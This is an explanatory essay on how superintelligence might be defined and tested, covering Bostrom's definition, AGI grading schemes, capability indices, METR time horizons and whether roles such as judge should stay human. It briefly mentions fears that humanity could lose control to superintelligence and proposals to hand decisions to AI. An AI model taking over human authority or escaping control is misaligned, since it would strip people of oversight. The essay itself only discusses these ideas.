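# How superintelligence could be recognised, and which roles would stay human

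## What is superintelligence, and why would anyone need a test for it?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Most writers now use the word for artificial systems, but a population of genetically enhanced people or an extraordinarily well-organised society could in principle qualify. There is no agreed way to tell whether a system is superintelligent. For decades this hardly mattered, because no machine came close. It matters now because companies promise superintelligence to their customers and legislators propose to ban it. Even if everyone agreed on a test, people would still have to decide whether to keep certain jobs for themselves, such as judge or head of government, that a machine would do better.

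### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The modern idea of superintelligence goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argued that such a machine would do it better than any person and could design machines better than itself. He expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

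A machine that designed better machines could start an intelligence explosion even if it were bad at diplomacy and poetry, and so didn't meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence. A machine that did meet the definition might still not start one, because further improvements could become so hard to find that the process stalls.

Most people now cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called an intellect superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He distinguished three forms such an intellect could take.

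A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest case is a copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At a thousand times normal speed, it would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that they far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees would not develop algebra even if they thought faster or a million of them worked together.

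Examiners would need different evidence for each of these forms. They could measure speed with a clock, though a person might eventually have reached the same answers. Every member of a collective might fail a test that the whole group would pass, so examiners would have to test the group. Quality would be harder to test because the best evidence for it would be work that no person could have produced, and the examiners might not be able to follow that work.

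### Superintelligence, AGI and chess engines

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people across that same range. A chess engine beats every human player but can only play chess, so nobody needs a new word for it beyond "superhuman at chess".

In theory, AGI comes some way before superintelligence, but the order is less clear in practice because machines' abilities are uneven. Computers already calculate and recall far better than people do. A system that had only just matched people in its weakest subject would be far ahead in its strongest, so the first undisputed AGI might already look superintelligent to someone who cared mainly about its strong subjects. Whether it would count as superintelligent depends on how many subjects it must lead in, and Bostrom's definition does not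 specify the number.

### Why the definition is not a test

An *operational criterion* defines a term by an observation or measurement that settles whether the term applies. For example, "too drunk to drive" becomes operational when it is defined as having at least 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, because two police officers with the same working equipment should then get the same answer.

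Bostrom's definition works like the first phrase. He left three of its terms open:

- "Greatly" sets no margin. A system might make a tenth fewer mistakes than the best specialists, or solve in an afternoon what they could not solve in a career.
- "Virtually all" permits some exceptions without saying how many, or whether some failures are too important to excuse.
- "Of interest" does not say whose interest counts. A software company, a hospital and a parliament would draw up very different lists.

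Suppose a system takes on a hundred kinds of professional work and beats the best human practitioners at ninety of them, thirty by an enormous margin and sixty by a slight one. The ten failures include calming a frightened patient and running a school. One assessor calls the system superintelligent because ninety out of a hundred is virtually all. Another disagrees because most of the wins are slight and the failures are in work that people care about a great deal. Because the assessors already agree on every result, more experiments would not settle the matter, and they need to decide what "superintelligent" means.

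This vagueness is not a serious fault in a definition meant to mark out the subject of a book. Philosophers and scientists often do useful work with vague concepts. Precise rules also have a weakness. A legal alcohol limit is measurable, but it misclassifies some drivers, because one just under the limit may be dangerous and one just over it may be fairly safe. A precise criterion for superintelligence would have the same weakness, probably in a worse form, because nobody has yet seen a clear case to check it against.

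### What people now mean by the word

Commercial use has made the vagueness worse. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, opened an earnings call by saying that the company was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people", as South (2026) reported in *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It*. By August he was arguing that wide distribution would empower individuals and keep the power of AI from concentrating in a few hands, according to *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (Mion, 2026).

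Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, seems to mean something different by superintelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes his warning that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Both men could be right if personal superintelligence is much weaker than what Wang fears, but Meta would then be using the same word for a consumer product and a possible end to human control.

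In the autumn of 2026 the US government gave the word a third use, as a name for AI in general. On September 22 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and proposed "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead. He then held a vote on his social network, Truth Social. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence". A week after the speech he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal departments to use the new name.

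The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, according to a summary from the law firm Wiley Rein, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The summary explains that the new name refers to whatever federal law already counts as AI, which means a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition makes no comparison with human ability, and a program that recommends films or filters spam would seem to qualify. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether to replace the current statutory one.

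The White House defended the change by saying that today's leading systems do much more than imitate or automate pieces of human intelligence. That is a fair complaint about the old name, "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy chose in his 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The old name was also partly salesmanship, and Alex Cranz (2026), in *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"*, calls it a marketing term from the start and sees "super" as more of the same. But McCarthy was naming a young field, whereas "superintelligence" was already a "term of art" (Croxton, 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*), so people who want to discuss machines that far exceed human ability now have to explain that they do not mean AI in general.

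Adoption of "SI" has been uneven. Moon (2026), in *AI 대신 SI* ("SI instead of AI"), a report for the South Korean news site iNews24, found that SpaceX had switched to "SI" in its third-quarter report and that Microsoft had used the term eight times in a letter to shareholders. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept "AI" in their earnings reports. Federal agencies often use both. Giella found a State Department page that describes an initiative as a flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep "AI". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would keep it too, except when referring to a model near or above "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's exception preserves the older meaning of superintelligence, but applying it requires knowing what level of ability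 counts.

Amanda Caswell (2026), in *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, asks for evidence before anyone accepts the new label. She is right to ask, but no one can meet that demand until someone has said what would count as evidence.

### What depends on the verdict

Loose use of the word "superintelligence" matters because several serious proposals depend on what it means. In early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and leading AI companies have suggested their own limits on how capable systems may become. A ban needs a definition that a court can apply. The definition in Trump's order is so broad that a ban based on it would outlaw film recommendations. Under Bostrom's definition, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system met the terms "greatly" and "virtually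 all", and the defendant would have every reason to look for an exception.

Whether a machine is judged superintelligent also matters for how much authority people give it. Wang urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. Others may come to see a handover as sensible, at least for some decisions, if a machine makes them better than people do. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed a test that asks whether a system could do a better job than any person as president or as head of a large company.

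A ban on superintelligence would come too late if it took effect only after one existed, so its supporters have reason to choose a threshold that a system would cross early, on fairly weak evidence. Someone deciding whether to put a machine in charge of a hospital system should instead want strong evidence, gathered over a long period, that the machine is as good as it appears. One threshold is unlikely to serve both purposes, because a system might well be capable enough to regulate as a possible superintelligence while the evidence is still far too weak to trust it as one.

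### Ability and the right to decide

Even strong evidence of ability would leave part of the second decision open. Suppose a judge has misread the sentencing law and is about to impose five years where the law allows three. A retired law professor watching the trial knows this law better than the judge does, and she is right about this case. If she stands up and pronounces a sentence of three years, no prison will act on it. The judge's mistaken sentence binds until a court with the power to correct it does so.

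The professor lacks *legitimacy*, the standing that gives an office-holder the right to decide for others. The judge has it through lawful appointment, and keeps it even when judging badly. *Perceived legitimacy* is the public's acceptance that a person has this right, which is separate from whether they do. Crowds have cheered usurpers and rejected properly elected governments. A survey of public trust can therefore show how people regard an office-holder, but not whether that person has a right to the office.

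The results of plenty of work don't depend on who does it or how they came to be doing it. If the professor adds up a column of figures correctly, the total is right. Translation and weather forecasting are mostly like this too. For such work, showing that a machine does it better is most of the case for giving it to the machine.

Judging involves a lot of work like that. A judge reads files, looks up precedents, weighs testimony and drafts reasons. These are *tasks*, and an examiner can test how well a person or a machine performs each one. A law clerk may already do several of them, including much of the drafting, but the judgment is still the judge's. The *role* is the office itself, with the power to make decisions that bind other people and the duty to answer for them. Doing the tasks well, as the professor does, doesn't give someone the role, and a judge who does them badly still holds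 it.

A test of superintelligence measures performance on tasks. A perfect score on every courtroom task would not make a machine a judge, and it would not make the professor one either. She could still take office next year if the proper authority appointed her, and a legislature could in principle pass a law opening the office to machines. Whether it should do so depends on what judges are for. If judges exist only to get sentences right, superior skill is a very strong claim to the job. But people may also be owed a judge who shares their position under the law and can be made to answer for the result, in which case skill is only one of the qualifications.

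## What must a test of superintelligence specify?

Turning Bostrom's definition into a test requires five choices: which domains to test, whom to compare the system with, how far ahead it must be, what resources each side may use, and what evidence to accept. A legislator drafting a ban faces the same choices. Two examiners who disagree on just one of them can reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Researchers have published several schemes for grading AI systems, but most are precise about only one or two of these choices.

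### Which domains, and how many of them

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, presents the best-known scheme, which grades systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so examiners would compare its English essays only with those of people fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. A system is either "narrow" or "general", and a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table lists the five levels of performance, with the paper's examples of narrow systems.

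| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

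A superintelligence is a general system at level 5. Stockfish, a chess engine, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, also reach level 5, but they are narrow systems.

General systems do better at some tasks than others, so Morris and colleagues grade them by the level they reach on "most" cognitive tasks. They do not specify which tasks or what proportion, but they expect the proportion to be very high and probably below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. They reject a permanent list of tasks because nobody could write down everything a general intelligence can do, and they want testers to keep adding new ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who find the division into "narrow" and "general" too crude and propose five grades of generality.

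If physical work is left out, a system that could diagnose every patient in a hospital and run its finances might reach level 5 without being able to take a blood sample. An examiner who included nursing and surgery in the test would fail the system.

A test of superintelligence could avoid arguments over which tasks to include by including all of them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the Legg-Hutter score as theoretical background. This score is a system's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. It leaves out no domain, but nobody could run the test because the list of tasks is infinite. Genewein and colleagues mention that one could restrict the score to tasks of current and future human interest, but people would then argue about whose interests count.

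*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed list of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10% of an "AGI score". The paper gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories.

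GPT-5's 57% is the sum of its ten marks. Someone who thinks a serious weakness should pull down the whole score would combine them differently. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines its own ten axes with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a zero on any axis makes the total zero. GPT-5 has a zero among its ten marks, so this method would reduce its total to zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recomputes AGI scores under a range of such rules, and *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) counts only a system's worst result in each family of tests.

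The choice of pass mark can also change the result. Suppose examiners set one test in each of 20 domains, and a system has a 95% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the examiners allow up to two failures, its chance of meeting the pass mark rises to about 92%.

Allowing two failures in 20 tests makes it easier for a weaker system to qualify. A system with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time, but it would pass at least 18 about 21% of the time. These figures assume that the results are independent. In practice, failures tend to cluster, because one weakness, such as a poor memory, can spoil several results at once. Clustering makes passing all 20 more likely than the figures suggest and narrows the difference between the two rules.

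Chojecki switches between the two. His condition for superintelligence requires a superhuman result in at least 95% of task families, and also requires one in every family. He notes that the stricter requirement makes the 95% figure redundant, but keeps the figure "as a reminder". Yet when he argues that a self-improving system will eventually become superintelligent, he treats 95% of families as enough. With 20 families, that would allow one failure, and the stronger system in the example would have a 74% chance of passing instead of 36%.

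A test should probably tolerate some failures. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that odd errors do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellence at one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not show that its abilities are broad. But a rule that only counts failures treats them all as equally serious. Under such a rule, a system could pass even if it could not learn new skills or tell when it needed help, and Morris and colleagues consider both abilities essential to generality. Examiners could instead make a few domains compulsory and allow failures only in the others.

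### Better than whom?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems with a well-educated adult, so their score cannot register superintelligence. A score of 100% means that a system has matched such an adult across the ten abilities, and the scale stops there. They explicitly exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people know between them. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so later achievements cannot raise that mark. Genewein and colleagues note one such achievement, an AI-produced proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move under an outside force.

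A system that is far ahead of people in most things can also get a low score. A system that stored no long-term memories could not score above 90%, even if it were the best mathematician and writer in history. These limits are not faults in a definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses ways of settling claims about AGI, rates this kind of definition highly for specifying exactly which people it uses for comparison. An optician's chart works in much the same way. It can show that someone has normal sight, but it can't distinguish them from someone with a telescope, because both would read the bottom line.

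A test for superintelligence needs a stronger comparator. The weakest option is to require that a system outperform any one person overall. A system that was second best in the world at each of 500 professions would pass, because no individual comes close to its range. But it would fail if examiners compared it with the best expert in each field, as Morris and colleagues do at level 5. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence, but they concede that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of it.

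Outperforming the best individual expert may be too low a bar, because people do most difficult work in groups. No single engineer can design an airliner, for example. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves the word "superintelligence" for abilities beyond those of large collections of top experts combined. Genewein and colleagues more specifically require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do the work perhaps ten times faster or more. Twenty thousand people working for ten years would put in 200,000 years of labour, about as much as a whole research field or a large corporation.

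A larger group does not always perform better, so humanity as a whole is not necessarily the highest bar for a test of superintelligence. Ten thousand poets would probably write a worse sonnet together than the best of them would alone. Genewein and colleagues therefore let the human side draw on the entire population and use whatever works best, whether one person or a group of the ideal size.

Nobody can run the comparison that these higher bars require. An examiner can hire a leading tax lawyer for an afternoon, but not 20,000 physicists for a decade to see whether they would have found the answer. The examiner would have to estimate what the physicists could have done, and people who disagreed about the verdict would probably disagree about the estimate too.

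Chojecki compares a system with groups of experts, but he also allows the best existing automated systems to stand in for those groups. If two systems were equally good and both far ahead of every human group, each could therefore prevent the other from qualifying as superintelligent.

### How large a margin?

Morris and colleagues set no minimum margin at level 5. A system that is very slightly better than the best person at most tasks qualifies, because it outperforms 100% of humans. Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" requires a larger margin, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to specify how much larger.

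*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets out the group's rule. A superintelligence must be twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a formula:

bar = best human + 2 × (best human − median professional)

Chess is a convenient example because players have numerical ratings. Suppose the best human player is rated 2,850 and the median professional 2,500. The gap is 350 points, so a bar set at twice that gap above the best player is 3,550, and an engine rated 3,650 would pass. If the examiners instead choose a typical club player, rated 1,600, as the reference, the gap grows to 1,250 points. The bar then rises to 5,350, which no engine approaches, even though only the reference player has changed.

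Oddly, the rule sets a higher bar when professionals are weaker, because this widens the gap that the system has to double. It would be harder for a machine to count as superintelligent in a badly trained profession than in a well-trained one with the same best performer.

The AI Futures Project noticed that the result depends on who belongs to a profession, so it tried to standardise the "median professional". It defined this as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, if they had all trained professionally for the task. This treats every profession alike, but the comparison is no longer with real people whom examiners could test. Nobody knows what median chess rating such trainees would reach, but if it were 2,000, the bar would be 4,550 and the engine would fail.

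Human chess players earn their ratings mostly against other people, and engines earn theirs against other engines. A rating predicts results only against opponents in the same pool, so subtracting a champion's rating from an engine's gives at best a rough estimate of how much stronger the engine is.

Some tasks also limit how far any system can outperform the best humans. Under the usual rating formula, a player 2,500 points behind an opponent should score about one point in 1.8 million games. If the human champion occasionally drew, even a perfect player could not achieve a lead that large. Spelling has the same limit, because the best human spellers rarely make mistakes. Examiners would have to exempt such tasks or accept a smaller margin.

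The scale examiners use to measure the gap also matters. The AI Futures Project converts ability into standard deviations, which measure how far someone is from the average relative to how much people vary. One ability in its model is "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. According to a reader's summary in the comments, the model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If that researcher is the best human, the rule puts a superintelligence three times as far above the median, at 9.3 standard deviations. On the model's assumptions, its taste would be 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51, times the median. If examiners measure taste directly, the best researcher is 2.7 above the median of 1, and tripling that gap sets the bar at only 9.1 times the median.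 The same commenter had "no idea" whether the model's assumptions would still hold so far beyond the human range.

Chojecki's margin works differently. The fifth level of his Autonomous AI scale, AAI-5, is superintelligence, and he calculates a standardised margin for each family of tasks:

m = (A − H) / (s / √n)

Here A is the system's average quality on the tasks, from 0 to 1, and H is the expert group's average. The number of tasks is n, and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences in quality between the system and the experts. The system passes if m reaches a threshold that the examiners publish beforehand, such as 2.

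The formula divides by a standard error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so a long enough test can turn a tiny lead into a pass. Suppose the system leads by 0.02 and s is 0.2. With 25 tasks, m is 0.5 and the system fails. With 400 tasks, m is 2 and it passes. With 10,000 tasks, m is 10. A short test can also fail a system with a much larger lead. On a family of five tasks, the fewest Chojecki allows, a system could lead by 0.3 and still fail with an m of about 1.7 if s were 0.4.

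So m measures how confident examiners can be that there is any lead at all, but "greatly exceeds" refers to the size of the lead. Examiners who care about both could choose a minimum lead, say 0.2, and set enough tasks to be confident that the true lead is at least that large.

A superhuman lead is only one of Chojecki's six conditions for AAI-5. In at least 80% of task families, the system's self-improvement must not be slowing, and in the others it may slow only slightly. The system must score at least 0.9 for coordination, assigning accurate probabilities, work completed per dollar and, if it is a robot, physical action. It must score at least 0.8 for how often it successfully adopts new tools or revises itself. Its overall score must be at least two fixed steps above the one it had on reaching AAI-4, his level for AGI. A system that beat every group of experts at everything would still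 fail if engineers froze it, because it would stop revising itself. AAI-5 removes Good's distinction between being extremely capable and being able to set off an intelligence explosion, because it requires both an enormous lead and continuing self-improvement.

### What may each side use?

Chojecki requires the system and the experts to work under identical constraints, including the same price caps. But the winner can depend on whether the two sides get equal time or equal money. Suppose a system solves a problem overnight using $1 billion of computing. It would easily beat any team given one night, but a team given $1 billion could hire thousands of specialists for years and might well beat the system.

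Under an equal-money test, a system could also come to count as superintelligent without changing, because chips got cheaper and software became more efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. If that continued, the $1 billion run would cost about $250,000 in six years, enough to pay one or two specialists for a year. The price cap is useful to a hospital deciding whom to employ, but someone worried about what a wealthy government could do with the system today should ignore it.

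The AI Futures Project's hypothetical test is generous, giving a system the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system passes if it could then automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at the required margin. A system that needed years of preparation or a national budget would fail.

It is harder to settle whether the people in the comparison may use AI. Morris and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. In their example, comparing a self-driving car with someone driving without any modern safety aids would not be very informative, because the realistic alternative is a person with some driver assistance.

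A test of superintelligence must specify whether the humans being compared with the system can use AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), a policy blueprint offered as a starting point for debate, describes superintelligence as AI capable of "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) gives the definition as outperforming the smartest humans, without mentioning AI assistance. The shorter definition is much easier to meet. A system might beat every unaided radiologist at reading scans and still lose to a radiologist with a good AI assistant.

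The definition leaves open which AI the people may use. If they have last year's model, the test partly measures how much AI has improved in a year. If they have the system under examination, the test shows whether people still have anything to add to its work. They can always copy its answer, so the system can beat them only when they make its work worse, perhaps by overruling it when it is right or by slowing it down.

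Genewein and colleagues consider a definition along these lines, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would qualify if help from a large group of people barely changed its performance. They decided against the definition because it might set a far higher bar than they wanted, and because the name could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, they would still have to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

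They limit the tens of thousands of experts in their comparison to the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without some limit, people could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. A fixed date also stops the human side from improving every time AI does. This is probably better for deciding whether a system is superintelligent, since otherwise the same machine could lose its status when the people it was compared with got better software. But the comparison is less useful to an employer deciding whether to replace staff with AI, because those staff would not be working with the tools of 2010. The employer should compare the system with people using the tools they would really use.

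### What evidence should count?

Morris and colleagues would accept a demonstration that a system can do the tasks. They do not require anyone to deploy it, since law or public opinion might prevent that for reasons unrelated to its ability. They also disregard how it gets its answers and whether it is conscious. These are sensible choices for a test of ability, but the best a system can do may be better than what people usually get from it. For example, they rated the pictures made by DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, at level 3, but thought the system might be only level 2 in practice, because most users could not write prompts that brought out its best work.

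Examiners have to decide who operates the system. Tests run by the makers' own engineers show something close to its full ability, which matters to anyone worried about misuse, while tests run by ordinary staff better indicate how it would perform in a hospital or a school. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a similar ambiguity in the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, which does not specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

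Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier than showing that it has. As Morris and colleagues point out, examiners can rule a system out by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. To show that it has reached the level, they have to keep inventing new tasks until any remaining failures are too unusual to matter in practice. They also need good measurements of human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework that builds on the levels, concludes that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Capability indices, which combine many benchmark results into one number, have the same gaps as those benchmarks.

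Repeated attempts can undermine even a well-designed test. The weaker system in the earlier example had a 21% chance of passing at least 18 of its 20 tests. If its developer ran it on three independent versions of the exam and published only the best result, the chance of publishing a pass would be about 50%. Chojecki's safeguards would help. He wants examiners to publish thresholds in advance, keep some test material hidden, and have other people recompute the results.

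Any test of superintelligence requires extrapolation, whatever safeguards it includes. To confirm that a system met the AI Futures Project's standard, examiners would have to judge its performance across 95% of American remote jobs, some of which take years to show results. If they tried it on a sample of jobs for a few months, they would have to argue that success there would carry over to the rest.

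## Can benchmark scores or training loss show it?

Nobody has run a test as broad as these definitions require, but AI companies and outside research groups regularly publish measurements of new systems. If one of those measurements could show that a system far surpassed people, such a broad test might be unnecessary.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Once good models solve nearly all the problems, their scores are too close to tell them apart, and researchers have to write a harder benchmark. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 have therefore usually been tested on different benchmarks, which makes them difficult to compare. Capability indices get round this by putting results from different benchmarks on one scale. The best known is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks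 AI progress.

The index uses item response theory, which exam boards also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *b*, and each AI model has an ability, θ. A third number, *a*, describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. In its basic form, the theory predicts a model's score like this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

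If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model one unit better 73%, and a model two units better 88%. Epoch AI's software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the published scores at once. This can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

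Only the difference between θ and *b* matters in this formula. Adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 fixes both, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). IQ scores are equally arbitrary, but psychologists set 100 at the average of a human population.

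In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Both are therefore further ahead of GPT-5 than GPT-5 was of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But these scores don't show whether either model is ahead of a good lawyer, because no lawyers have been scored on the index. The index could rise for another ten years without showing when models overtook people.

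Epoch AI could add human scores to the ECI. One person taking every test would do badly, since few chemists can also debug an operating system, so a fairer comparison would be an imaginary person with the best human result on each benchmark. Morris and colleagues use the same comparison for their top level, but adding it to the ECI would not make the tests any broader. When Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up, it found them in three measures, including the ECI, and warned that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The comparison would therefore mainly show when models passed people at that sort of work.

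The index is very useful for comparing models with each other. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the method that gives better estimates of how certain a gap between two models is.

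### Tasks that take people a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale based on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

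To measure a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI model on each task six times, fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and that models usually finish much faster. It also notes that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the people are new to each project, so a task that takes them two hours might take a regular employee much less.

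By early 2026 the best models failed few of the tasks used to test them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks that narrow the estimate most are those a model fails about half the time, and the test set had few of these left, which made the upper limit especially uncertain. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

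In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

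The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, while no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. METR (2026) lowered some recent horizon estimates by up to 20% after correcting a modelling mistake. Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

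Extending the trend tells us little about when AI will reach superintelligence, because nobody can time a large enough project to check the result. Genewein and colleagues' bar is ten years of work by 20,000 experts, or 400 million hours if each works 2,000 hours a year. A horizon that started at a 40-hour week and doubled every 3.6 months would reach that total in about seven years. But METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, since people could share them out. If only the length of the project counts, the target is 20,000 hours, and the same trend reaches it in less than three years.

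The scale also stops working for the tasks that would show superintelligence most clearly. If no person has ever completed a task, there is no human time to record. METR could estimate a time, as it already does for some longer tasks, but the correct estimate for work beyond human ability might be that people would never finish.

### Paid work

Employers care about a different range of tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses tasks collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 complete freelance projects, such as animations, product designs and architectural plans. A model passes a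 project if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the work a freelancer was paid for.

The two tests came out within weeks of each other in autumn 2025. Graders rated the best model's work on GDPval as good as or better than the expert's almost half the time, while the best system on the Remote Labor Index passed 2.5% of projects. Models are much stronger now, but the gap between those first results still shows how much scores depend on the choice of work. GDPval tasks came with clear instructions and mostly asked for documents, slides or spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people days and required video, 3D models or other files that AI systems handled badly.

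Even a perfect score on either test would fall well short of Bostrom's definition. A model that beat the professional on every GDPval task might be only slightly better each time, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of the lead. The professional is also just one competent practitioner, who may be far from the best in the field.

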